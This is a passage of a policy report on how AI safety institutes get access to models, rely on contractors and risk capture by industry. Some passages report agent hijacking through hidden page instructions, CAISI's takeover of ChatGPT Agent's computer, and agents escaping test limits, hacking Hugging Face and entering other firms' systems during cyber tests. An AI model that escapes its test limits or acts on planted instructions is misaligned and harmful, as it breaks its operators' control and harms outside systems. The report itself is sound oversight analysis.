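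Simulated tasks have a different weakness. A model can process an insurance claim in a simulation that leaves out the insurer's legacy system and the employee who has to check the result. In the interviews by Pan and colleagues, such systems and checks were often what limited an agent. A forecast of job losses based only on simulations could therefore be too high, at least for the next few years. An insurer that had tried the same task could help correct it.

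Because Microsoft deploys AI, it knows more about AI in use than a company that only trains models. But it mostly sees its own part of a client's system. It may know that a client's employee accepted a suggested reply, but not that the reply was wrong and the customer complained a month later.

### Google's computer-using agents in Singapore

In August 2025 Google began a trial of computer-use agents with the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, IMDA and GovTech that lasted about four months. These agents work from images of the screen and operate software much as a person does. In principle they can use old programs that other software cannot connect to, so they could help with the integration problems that held back several of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed. The Cyber Security Agency's *AI Agents* (2026) summarises the findings, which came out in May 2026. The partners chose three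 uses with different levels of risk.

In the first, an agent checked government websites by measuring response times, trying the search function and looking for broken or unfinished pages. It correctly identified the faults that testers had planted, including dead pages, filler text and addresses from a test version of the site. Unlike an ordinary testing script, which follows fixed steps, the agent could interpret a page it hadn't seen before.

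Planting faults is a good way to find out what an agent misses, but it doesn't show how often the agent raises false alarms. On a site with 1,000 pages, 10 of them broken, an agent that finds all 10 but also flags 5% of the sound pages will produce about 60 reports, five out of six of them wrong. The agency's summary gives no figure for false alarms.

In the second use, an agent tested the safety of chatbots before deployment to see whether they met the government's requirements. It worked across several languages and formats and greatly reduced manual effort. The agency calls the agent reliable but says the implementation was "not entirely error free", and gives no error rate. Wrongly passing a chatbot is worse than wrongly failing one, because the chatbot may then give the public dangerous advice, whereas a wrong fail takes someone an hour to investigate.

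The third use carried the most obvious risk to individuals. An agent guided people applying for social assistance, or the social workers helping them, through the application. The agency says this could reduce the need for helplines, in-person help and follow-up on incomplete forms. The agency does not say how many applications the agent helped to complete correctly. If the agent misreads one line about a family's income, the family could lose its payment, and applicants who need the most help may have trouble spotting the mistake.

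The partners reported four kinds of risk:

- People might not have enough control over decisions that affect someone's life.
- Safeguards might conflict with the flexibility that users need, especially in testing. A tester may, for instance, need the agent to type offensive messages to a chatbot.
- Hidden instructions on a page could trick the agent into unwanted actions, including running an attacker's code.
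- The agent might expose personal data.

They recommended starting with controlled tests and expanding gradually. A person should approve higher-risk actions in advance, while review afterwards is enough for lower-risk actions that staff can reverse, as long as anyone affected has a way to complain. Under that rule, an agent could look for dead links unsupervised but would presumably need permission to submit a benefit application. Agents should also be secure by default, with limits on how far an organisation can customise them.

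For the longer term, the partners suggested supplementing screenshots with other methods when a screen shows a lot of information and accuracy matters. They also discussed having several agents check one another's work, and noted that today's login and permission systems are designed for human users.

The advice is sensible, but Google helped to write it, and parts of it suit Google. The partners describe security as a responsibility shared by the supplier, the organisation that uses the agent, and the end user. That is fair, since the organisation decides what the agent may open, but it also limits how much blame the supplier takes. In its summary, the agency says that agents from different companies will need common open standards, and it gives Google's own Agent2Agent protocol as the example. Singapore's agencies might have reached the same conclusions alone. They could have made this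 easier to judge by publishing the error counts and a short note of any disagreements with Google.

The agencies ran the trial on their own services, so their staff could see the agent's mistakes without relying on Google to report them. This gave them one advantage over CAISI and AISI, which learn about deployment mostly from other people's accounts.

### The dispute over AISI's access

In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this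 had been the policy for every new frontier model.

Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from all but a set of American organisations. It said it was working with the US government to expand access at home and abroad. Politico took this as a sign that Anthropic had agreed to the request. The company gave AISI no explanation, according to a Bloomberg story that NDTV Profit published as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

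The American argument has some merit, because if a model can find unknown flaws in software, the first government to use it can repair its own systems before others learn of the flaws. But Britain uses much of the same software, and AISI works with the agency that protects British networks. The argument supports a delay of perhaps a few weeks, during which the two governments could share the flaws they found.

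Even a short delay can use up most of the time available. If a company submitted a model 30 days before release, the most Trump asked for in his June order, and only American testers had access for the first 25 days, AISI would have five days left. It could run its automated tests in that time, but finding ways around a model's safeguards often takes people weeks of trial and error.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its position on Britain's testing of AI models (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed the next day that AISI would get models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days (*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026).

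Narayan had lobbied for the change and credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the agreements between AISI and the companies played any part. When asked how long the new arrangement would last, Narayan said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when it relied on someone else's technology.

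The pressure here came from the company's own government, which had not signed the agreements, whereas discussions of voluntary access usually focus on the risk that a company will change its mind. After the export controls on Mythos and Fable, a company could not easily ignore a request from the White House.

### Access since October

OpenAI, at least, still gives AISI special access. On 1 December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had completed its hardest cyberattack test with their usual safeguards switched off. It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra had been released when AISI tested it, so the result is better evidence of access to unrestricted versions than of early access. AISI plans to run the test on other companies' models too, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

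The test, called Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The first time AISI used the test, GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in just over five hours without human help. AISI regards its findings as a minimum estimate of what the models can do. But the simulated company had no security staff to notice the intruder, so the result doesn't show how often the same attack would succeed against a well-defended bank.

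Those five months also show how an interruption can disrupt an institute's testing. An institute has to build its tests long before it knows which models it will receive. If a developer withdraws, the institute can still test the public version, but that version's safeguards may block the attack used in the test.

The British government has continued to rely on persuasion. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to be transparent and offered AISI's help with independent evaluations. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also points to another £500 million in the Budget for projects that include testing advanced models, improving cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The money could pay for many more tests like Zero Energy, but it doesn't oblige anyone to hand over a model.

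### Whether access should stay voluntary

Voluntary agreements are quick to make and change. Singapore and Google completed their trial in about four months, and CAISI says it drafted its agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with developments in AI. Parliament or Congress might take years to pass a law on access, and by then the testing described in the law could be obsolete.

Companies may also be more candid with a body that can't punish them. A bank may be wary of testing its AI with the FCA because the FCA can punish it, and developers might be less willing to give CAISI models without safeguards if CAISI could fine them for what it found.

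The agreements can also lead to safer products. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. CAISI's staff combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking. In about half of their attempts, they could take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. This is the company's own account, but it is specific, and companies rarely volunteer that an attack worked so often. A test of the model alone would probably have missed the problem, because the attack depended on the software around it.

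Such detail is unusual. CAISI lists "voluntary product improvements" among the benefits of its May agreements but names none. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, without saying which ones the companies fixed. Each institute could publish the number of serious flaws it has reported and the number still unfixed after 90 days, without describing any of them. Outsiders could then judge how much the companies act on the reports.

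The main argument against voluntary terms is that a company can withdraw when its interests change, and may be most tempted to do so when its own engineers are worried about a model. An institute that fears losing access also has a reason to keep quiet about what it finds. In a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits and hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. She sent the letter on 4 September, nearly three weeks before Politico's report, which gave further grounds for her question.

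A legal right of access would help when a company refused, but it might not have settled the September dispute, because a British law cannot stop the US government from restricting what American companies export. AISI would therefore be unwise to depend on early access alone, even if Parliament made it compulsory.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI take on work that relies less on developers' goodwill, such as helping to set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure. They warn against stretching its technical staff too thin and don't think it should lead the government's own use of AI. But AISI could still learn from that use. Narayan said in October that two government pilots had used advanced AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, and that officials were trying to patch them faster. The departments involved could tell AISI how many of these were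 real, how long each took to fix and how much staff time went on false alarms, without needing any developer's agreement.

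## Contractors and staff from industry

An institute that gets early access to a model still needs people who know how to test it. Many of those people work for developers, or for the small firms that developers hire to test their models. The institute can pay one of these firms, borrow a specialist from another employer for a few months, or recruit someone. The people it brings in often have ties to the companies it examines.

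### Why institutes buy or borrow expertise

Pay is the simplest reason institutes rely on contractors and staff from industry. The main US federal pay scale stops a little under $200,000 a year, and a developer can offer an experienced AI researcher several times that, often plus shares. CAISI couldn't match such offers even if the rules allowed it, because 20 specialists at $500,000 each would use up its entire $10 million annual budget. *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* (Frenkel, 2026) reports that Irregular, an Israeli start-up that tests models for cyber risks, has about 45 employees and has raised roughly $80 million from investors, which is eight times CAISI's annual budget.

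Some skills are also scarce. In January 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which AISI belongs to, paid the American security firm Trail of Bits £255,600 to evaluate AI safeguards, without inviting other bids. DSIT stated in *AI Safety Guardrails Evaluation* (2024) that only Trail of Bits could supply the service, "owing to technical reasons". Officials used the same wording that March to hire Turing Innovations for tests with human experts, according to DSIT's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts*. The phrase is the legal ground for skipping a competition, so it is weak evidence of how hard officials looked for another supplier. But in January AISI was two months old and had only just begun recruiting for about 30 posts, according to PublicTechnology, so it could hardly have done the work itself.

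Testing time is also limited. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours, in which the firm runs thousands of simulations or more on the new model and on others for comparison. A small public team would struggle to do this unless it had built the tests and hired the staff well in advance. Such deadlines are hard on contractors too. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, list them among the obstacles to confidence in outside assessments.

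### Scale AI and the US institute

Scale AI, best known for preparing the data that developers use to train models, became the American institute's first outside evaluator before the institute changed its name to CAISI. Scale's research arm and the institute were to develop new tests together, possibly in mathematics, reasoning and coding. Scale would then run them for any developer that volunteered.

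According to Scale AI, a developer of any size could take the tests once and choose whether to share the results with the US institute and its counterparts abroad. The institute would use the results to inform standards and policy, and the developer could use them to improve the model before release.

The arrangement costs the government little, and a small developer that could never get a week of CAISI's time can still have its model tested. But each developer sees its score before deciding whether to share it, so the institute may receive mostly good scores. It would then base its standards on a sample that makes models look better than they are. Responses to a request for information can give a similarly favorable picture of deployers. The institute could fix this by requiring developers to decide before the test whether to share the result.

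Scale compares the tests to college readiness exams. Such exams are a weak guide to how a student will do in a particular job, and the tests have a similar limit. The announcement does not cover, for example, a model that a bank has connected to its own records.

Scale argues that without firms like itself, governments would have to build their own testing systems, which would be slow, expensive and unlikely to meet demand. That is probably true of routine tests, but Scale sells testing and so has a commercial interest in the argument. An institute that never runs a test will also find it hard to notice when a contractor's test is wrong.

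Scale has an unusually direct conflict of interest because it also sells services to developers. If it supplied a developer with 10,000 worked coding problems for training and then tested the finished model on similar problems, the model would look better than it is, even if nobody at Scale intended this. In June 2025, after the agreement, Meta bought 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive. A rival of Meta might reasonably hesitate to give Scale an unreleased model.

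The announcement also does not specify who owns the tests. If Scale owns them, the institute might be unable to give them to another evaluator, and a government standard based on them would favour Scale over its competitors.

### What AISI has bought

According to British procurement notices, the first of three contracts with Pattern Labs, a start-up registered in the United States, ran from February to April 2024 and covered cyber evaluation, analysis of safeguards and advice. DSIT awarded it directly and later raised its value by half, from £195,434 to £293,151 (DSIT, 2024).

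The other two contracts began on 17 September 2024. One, worth £459,000, required the firm to plan and design a full set of tests for abilities that could greatly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, and to advise DSIT on how to use them. The other, worth £459,875, required it to investigate weaknesses in the safeguards of advanced models and how to repair them. DSIT listed reports, code and datasets among the possible products of this work. The three contracts total just over £1.2 million.

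Under the last of them, the firm's team met an AISI researcher once a week. Those meetings may have been as useful as the code. A test of a model's hacking ability goes out of date as models improve, and AISI's staff can update it themselves if they understand why the contractor built it as it did, rather than having to hire the contractor again because they only have the files.

The notices don't state who holds the rights to the tests. If a contractor may reuse them, it can sell them to a developer, which could then train its next model on the tasks AISI plans to set. AISI therefore needs both a copy of each test and control over who else sees it.

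Pattern Labs had a commercial interest in pleasing developers. According to PublicTechnology, when the firm won the contract on safeguards, it was telling potential customers on its website, "We enable labs to push the frontier of technology". The firm later renamed itself Irregular. Holmes reports in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired it. Such a firm helps a government decide what to test while earning money, or hoping to, from the companies whose models will be tested.

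Such a firm's work for developers is also part of the reason to hire it. Someone who has tested unreleased models for several companies knows which tests have become too easy and which safeguards tend to fail. Confidentiality agreements will prevent her from naming the company, but she can still tell AISI that a planned test is a waste of money. An institute that refused to hire anyone with developers as clients would avoid the conflict of interest but lose much of this knowledge.

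AISI has had more choice of suppliers since then, at least for some work. In July 2025 it chose Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation, from 18 bidders to provide research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous capabilities. The contract was worth £5 million, twice the first estimate. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) weights quality at 70%, price at 20% and social value at 10%. None of the published criteria concerns a bidder's other clients, though officials may have checked separately for conflicts of interest.

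AISI has also paid an intermediary to buy evaluations on its behalf. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's public record of contracts, lists £2.3 million for Smarter Society to administer a fund for outside evaluations, which AISI needed to "massively increase" its supply of evaluations. The contract ended in March 2025, about six months before the notice appeared, so anyone worried about a conflict of interest would have learned of it too late to object.

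Contractors can supply facts as well as tests. In 2024 AISI wanted a partner to map the safeguards of selected commercial AI systems and ways to get around them. Contracts Finder (2024) describes the partner as a "significant strategic collaborator" that would contribute key information directly to AISI's assessments. Faculty, a London AI company, won the contract, according to DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024). AISI still writes the assessments, but if the contractor leaves out a weakness, AISI may well leave it out too.

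A contractor doing essential work is difficult to replace. In June 2026 DSIT gave Avella Security a short-term contract to continue providing security and programme support at AISI, saying that the work could not be interrupted (DSIT, 2026). This is a sensible reason to keep a supplier for a few months, but it also strengthens the supplier's position when the next contract comes up.

Only one of these contracts concerns what happens after organisations install AI. AISI hired RAND Europe, a research institute, to develop ways of identifying and monitoring the risks of connecting advanced AI to critical national infrastructure. The contract is worth £348,959, according to DSIT's *CNI Monitoring*, about a fourteenth as much as the Rethink Priorities contract. The monitoring will still depend on information from power companies and hospitals.

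### Secondment

In a secondment, someone works at the institute for a fixed period and then returns to their employer, which often keeps paying some or all of their salary. This lets the institute work around the pay limits, and it is a particularly good way to bring in knowledge about deployment. For example, a bank engineer who has spent two years connecting agents to payment systems could tell CAISI within a day whether the permissions in its replica office are realistic.

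Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a US federal agency can borrow staff from universities, state and local governments and certain nonprofits, normally for up to two years at a time. The act doesn't let agencies borrow staff from companies. A bank could instead send an engineer to work with NIST under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), and the bank may own anything the engineer invents there.

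A secondee's divided loyalty is easier to see than a contractor's, since everyone knows where she will be working next year. A secondee from a bank who knows that its AI agent regularly sends money to the wrong account probably can't tell the institute. She may also prefer a standard that her bank already meets. A secondee from a developer brings an additional risk, because she could return with detailed knowledge of tests the institute will run on her employer's next model. The institute can keep her away from those tests, but then it loses the help it most wanted from a developer.

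Institutes could also send their own staff to work at organizations that use AI. An evaluator who spent three months in a hospital would see how nurses use an AI system on a busy night, and would still be employed by the institute. Hospitals would have to trust her with patients' records and their own mistakes, so some would refuse. The placement would cost a quarter of her annual salary, far less than any of the contracts above.

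### Recruitment and the Collin Burns case

A permanent recruit from industry brings knowledge that is hard to specify in a contract, such as which results worry a developer's engineers and which they show to visitors. The methods she develops also stay with the government. In the United States, what a federal employee writes as part of the job has no domestic copyright, and in Britain the Crown owns the copyright in what civil servants write for work. But she may still own shares in her former employer, have friends there, or hope to go back, and an institute that employs many people with the same background may come to share their outlook after a few years.

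CAISI's search for a director in 2026 showed how differently people can judge the same career. Collin Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and according to MeriTalk he had worked at Anthropic since December 2024. He moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic equity to run CAISI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that he was out four days into the job, citing a Washington Post story that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic.

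A Commerce Department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction while he was still completing the hiring formalities, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). MeriTalk, again citing the Post, reports that the White House acted after it realised he had worked for Anthropic. If so, nobody had checked his background carefully, because his LinkedIn profile listed the job.

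On paper, Burns was close to ideal for CAISI, whose main work is testing models from companies like the two he had worked for. He would have known what to ask them for, and giving up his equity removed his direct financial stake in Anthropic's success.

The objection to him had some merit, however. A director who had recently left Anthropic would have decided how hard to test its models, and selling shares doesn't change what someone thinks of his old colleagues. He could have stepped aside whenever CAISI tested a model from either former employer, but those were two of the five developers that had agreements with CAISI by May, so stepping aside would have kept him out of too much of a director's job.

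The politics make the case harder to interpret. In March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons. Conflict-of-interest rules usually exist to stop an official from favouring a former employer at the public's expense. The White House may have been worried about that, or it may simply have disliked Anthropic. It isn't clear from the public accounts which was the reason, but it would have been if there had been a written rule before the appointment.

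The next director, Chris Fall, had spent nearly four years at the research nonprofit MITRE and had earlier run the Energy Department's Office of Science. He had no comparable tie to a developer. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he resigned after three months, too short a tenure to judge whether an outsider does the job better. Any researcher CAISI approaches now will know that Burns gave up his equity to take a job that lasted four days.

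### One testing firm and four developers

In 2026 Meta acknowledged that its models had entered another organisation's systems while Irregular was testing the models. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests in May. OpenAI and Anthropic had already reported cases of their own. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular told the developers in late July and now attributes the cases at all four to a single issue. Constantin treats the cases mainly as a failure to manage a supplier. OpenAI discusses its case separately from the attack on Hugging Face.

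One critic quoted by The Record called Irregular's description wordplay, because "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Anthropic alone had described three incidents. He is right about the language, but the common cause should worry an institute, because one small firm's mistake affected four of the largest developers in the world.

The three AISI contracts with Pattern Labs had ended almost a year before these tests, so the contracts played no part in them. But AISI and the developers have used the same small group of suppliers. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*, relaying a CNBC report, describes Irregular, METR and Apollo Research as among the few organisations able to do advanced cyber testing. OpenAI and Anthropic said they were still working with Irregular.

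Some invented numbers show what sharing a tester does to the risk. Suppose that any testing firm has a 5% chance each year of a serious error that affects all its clients. If four developers share one firm, there is a 5% chance that all four are affected in the same year. If each has its own firm and the errors are independent, the chance of all four going wrong is

0.05⁴ = 0.00000625

or one in 160,000. The chance that at least one goes wrong rises, though, from 5% to about 18.5%. Using more firms would therefore mean more frequent accidents and smaller ones. It would also make errors easier to notice. When every developer takes the same faulty test, comparing their scores won't reveal the fault, whereas a second firm's results might.

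A firm with many clients can also be the first to see that they share a problem, as an integrator can. In this case, the public learned of the problem in stages over seven weeks. Irregular said it had timed its report to follow comments from "all relevant customers", but the report apparently came out in August, about a month before Google's confirmation, so its readers could not have known that a fourth developer was involved. An institute that hires such a firm could require it to report serious testing failures promptly, including those at other clients, with names removed if necessary.

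A contractor may find this hard to accept when the other clients provide most of its income. Developers decide whom to invite, and an interviewee in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said evaluators "have to stay on their good side". Public contracts could give testing firms an income that doesn't depend on developers' goodwill. AISI's contracts with Pattern Labs, worth £1.2 million over 17 months, may have done so to some extent, though the firm has since raised $80 million and needs the money less.

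Integrators are now entering the evaluation market too. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic, which promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside the company, has joined with Accenture to set up a full evaluation practice. Accenture knows far more than most testing firms about what happens when a client connects a model to old software. But it also earns money by making those connections, and it could lose both a partner and some installation work if it judged Anthropic's models poorly. A national institute could hire Accenture to count the faults it has seen at its clients, and have an organisation that doesn't install the models judge them.

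## How partnership can turn into capture

A testing firm that earns most of its income from developers has a conflict of interest, and so does a bank engineer on loan to CAISI. Such a conflict amounts to capture only if it changes what the institute does, in the companies' favour and at the public's expense, which is much harder to show than the conflict itself. Araujo and colleagues noted in 2024 that the first institutes had worked closely and productively with industry, and that some analysts worried about their impartiality.

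### What counts as capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. He listed four things an industry may want from the state: money, limits on new competitors, help against substitute products, and fixed prices. An industry often gains more from limits on new competitors than from money, because a subsidy attracts new firms that want a share of it.

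One of Stigler's examples is trucking. In the early 1930s American railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks, and every state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Across the country, Stigler found stricter limits where rail journeys were short, where trucks took the most business. But states with better roads tended to allow heavier trucks. This suggests that some states were simply protecting their roads, so the same rule could serve both the railways and the public.

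Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* points out that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although it is now the standard reference for the idea. An essay in ProMarket, the publication of a research centre named after Stigler, criticises him for overclaiming.

Carpenter and Moss set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Their definition, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, requires that regulation be repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A critic therefore has to say what the public interest required, show that the regulator departed from it more than once, and show that the industry caused the departure. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter add that capture can be partial.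 An institute could therefore be independent about cyberattacks but far too trusting about chatbots.

Later writers described subtler forms of capture. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls one of them "information capture". *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes this as well-resourced participants gaining an advantage by submitting large volumes of technical information. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more broadly, to include withholding information and steering attention towards some problems and away from others.

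James Kwak wrote about "cultural capture" in connection with the financial crisis. According to Wei and colleagues, it works through group identity, relationships and status. An official may side with a company because he identifies with its staff, knows them personally or admires them. The company may not have intended this, and the official's bias would then fail Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, however much it harmed the public.

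### What there is to capture in an institute

CAISI and AISI can't license a company, fix a price or keep a rival off the market, so they can offer little of what Stigler thought industries wanted from regulators. But they decide which risks to test for, how to test, what to publish and what to recommend as a standard, and companies care about all of these.

When an institute chooses which risks to study, it also decides how to divide its effort between models and deployed applications. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that companies would get requirements moved from developers to deployers. Others said that companies had pushed for rules on particular uses of AI instead of rules on the models. Banks and hospitals do see faults that model tests miss, but developers have an extra reason to encourage an institute to look for those faults, because they would benefit if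 it tested models less as a result.

A company can also influence a result less visibly, through the choice of test method. Suppose an attack on an agent works 5% of the time. An institute that tries it once will probably report that the agent resisted. If it tries ten times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A company that persuades the institute to save time by testing once therefore makes its product look safer without anyone falsifying a result.

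Delaying publication may be enough to weaken a finding's effect. A finding that comes out six months after a model's release is of little use to a hospital that has already bought the model.

Standards come closest to what Stigler had in mind. If a voluntary standard requires $200,000 of testing and insurers start to insist on it, Microsoft will hardly notice the cost, but a firm with ten employees may have to give up. The experts worried less about this than about rules that were too weak or didn't exist, and companies using AI policy against competitors came up in only three interviews. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep rivals out, though large ones have used existing rules to their advantage. It opposes a central AI regulator, partly because many other groups could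 try to sway it, including schools, healthcare providers, financial firms and lawyers. Many of these groups deploy AI. An association of financial advisers that helped an institute write a test for AI advice might care more about its members' fees than about their clients.

### Dependence on access

Suppose an institute finds a serious weakness in a new model and has to decide whether to publish. Publication would be worth 10 units to the public, because customers could take precautions. Future access to the company's models is worth 50. Officials think there is a 30% chance that the company will end its cooperation if they publish, so the expected loss is

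0.30 × 50 = 15

This exceeds 10, so the institute keeps silent. It would publish if the chance of losing access were below 20%, or if the finding were worth more than 15. An institute in this position would probably still warn the public about a catastrophe. It suppresses moderately important findings, which buyers would want when comparing two products.

The company does not have to threaten anyone and may never learn that officials considered publishing, so a critic may have no "intent and action" to prove.

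The institute could also tell the company about the flaw privately. If a quiet repair achieves 6 of the 10 units and doesn't put access at risk, private reporting is better than silence, which achieves nothing, or publication, which has a net value of −5. Private reporting is often the right choice anyway, because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. But outsiders then can't tell whether the company repaired the flaw or ignored the report.

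The institute's reasoning is mistaken, however, if it always decides this way, because the value of future access depends on what the institute will do with it. Suppose that 30 of the 50 units would come from findings it publishes later, and 20 from private repairs. An institute that never publishes will never get the 30, so its access is worth only 20. The expected loss from publishing then falls to 0.30 × 20 = 6, and the institute should have published. A series of cautious decisions that each looked sensible can leave officials protecting access that is worth much less than they think.

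If the institute has a legal right of access, it loses nothing by publishing, so it publishes and the public gains 10 units. In practice, a company's engineers could still be unhelpful even if a law made the company hand over its model. If their goodwill accounts for 10 of the 50 units, the expected loss is 3, which is less than the public's gain, so the institute should still publish.

All these numbers are invented, and there is no public record of an institute suppressing a result to keep its access. AISI published OpenAI's results on its hardest cyberattack test, which is mild evidence against such suppression. The evidence would be stronger if the results were more embarrassing, since a developer may not mind hearing that its model is extremely capable. The September dispute over AISI's access also weakens the case for staying silent, because the pressure came from the White House and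 a discreet institute would have lost access too.

### Control of information

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who know they lack expertise ask for help from people who have it, and those people have their own interests.

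Companies can withhold what they know. Experts in nine of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues considered "information management" an important channel of influence. Examples included OpenAI disclosing less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and companies claiming to have no information about working conditions at their data suppliers. An institute that tests a model without knowing how the company trained it may not know where to look for faults. An institute that studies deployment depends on the company using the model, such as a bank, to decide which events count as incidents.

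A company can also tell the truth selectively. One interviewee said that companies share examples of responsible use partly to suggest that regulation isn't needed. Singapore's case studies could be used this way, because the companies describe the tests but keep the results private. Nothing suggests that the participants joined for that reason, but a minister who read 30 such studies could easily conclude that deployers have the risks under control.

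The evidence that industry floods officials with information is weaker. Only one interviewee raised it, citing the large number of industry comments on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Tran and colleagues looked for signs of it in responses to 40 federal requests for comment on AI. They began with 13,698 comments, removed very short ones, mass campaigns and unusable files, and counted the citations in the remaining 2,664.

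Businesses included fewer citations in their comments than most other organisations. In comments of equal length, universities provided 2.4 times as many citations as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture.

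They also suggest that businesses citing their own research may be a form of it. Their figures make this doubtful, because 40.3% of the research articles that universities cited came from the commenter's own institution, compared with 15.6% for businesses. Businesses did stand out for how much of their own cited work had not been peer reviewed (64.1%).

Counting citations is a rough way to measure technical information. A bank that describes how its agent failed gives CAISI valuable information without citing anything, and a company with private access to officials may leave its best evidence out of a public comment. The results therefore weaken the claim that companies overwhelm officials with research, but they provide little evidence about whether companies withhold information.

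It is also hard to tell which comments officials acted on. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. According to the study, this is because agencies mention rejected comments to protect themselves in court. So if a NIST report thanked a company for its views, that would not show that the company had influenced the report.

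### Shared outlook

Experts in seven of the interviews worried about status. One described company executives who dismiss outside experts as old and out of date, and say that anyone who had built an AI system would know there was nothing to fear. This argument suits developers, because nearly everyone who has built a frontier model has worked for one. It could impress an institute trying to recruit those people.

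Evaluators can absorb the industry's outlook in more ordinary ways. One interviewee noted that AI auditors speak at the same events as the companies they assess. But no interviewee suggested that officials had come to identify with the AI industry, as Kwak says officials did with the financial industry. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, when the American institute was about three months old, and several people have since moved between developers and institutes.

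A shared outlook may not always help the companies. Someone who has worked at a developer may be more frightened of biological weapons than a career civil servant is, and test for them more thoroughly. Less dramatic subjects may get less attention as a result. Araujo and colleagues report criticism that the institutes specialise too narrowly and may neglect fairness and bias. An academic told Wei and colleagues that the focus on generated text and images lets police and military uses of AI escape attention. But ministers gave the institutes a narrow remit, so their narrow focus isn't evidence that former industry staff set the priorities.

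An institute could easily check whether staff who used to work for AI developers rank risks differently from their colleagues. It could give everyone the same list of 20 risks and ask each person to rank them privately. If the former developer employees consistently put biased hiring software near the bottom and everyone else put it in the middle, the difference would be worth discussing, though it wouldn't prove that either group was wrong.

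### Unequal capacity to take part

According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry hired 85% of them. Much of this lobbying targeted Congress, but the same companies can afford to send people to NIST.

Trade associations add to the influence of large companies. Two European interviewees said that the largest members often have the most control over an association's position. Another expert called the appearance of industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments tend to defer to it.

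Ordinary politics sometimes favours small firms. When the US government introduced oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received 3.8%. Stigler argued that this happened because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. A technical working group gives no similar advantage to a hospital that can't spare anyone to read the drafts. Keeping politicians out of technical work protects it from political interference, but may leave it more open to influence from companies with large policy teams.

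### How strong the interview evidence is

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with current and former congressional staff, academics and other researchers, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Thirteen interviews were with Americans or people at American organisations, three with EU experts and one with a British expert. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

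The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence, asked for any that were missing, and then asked which mattered most in AI policy.

| Channel | Interviews | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
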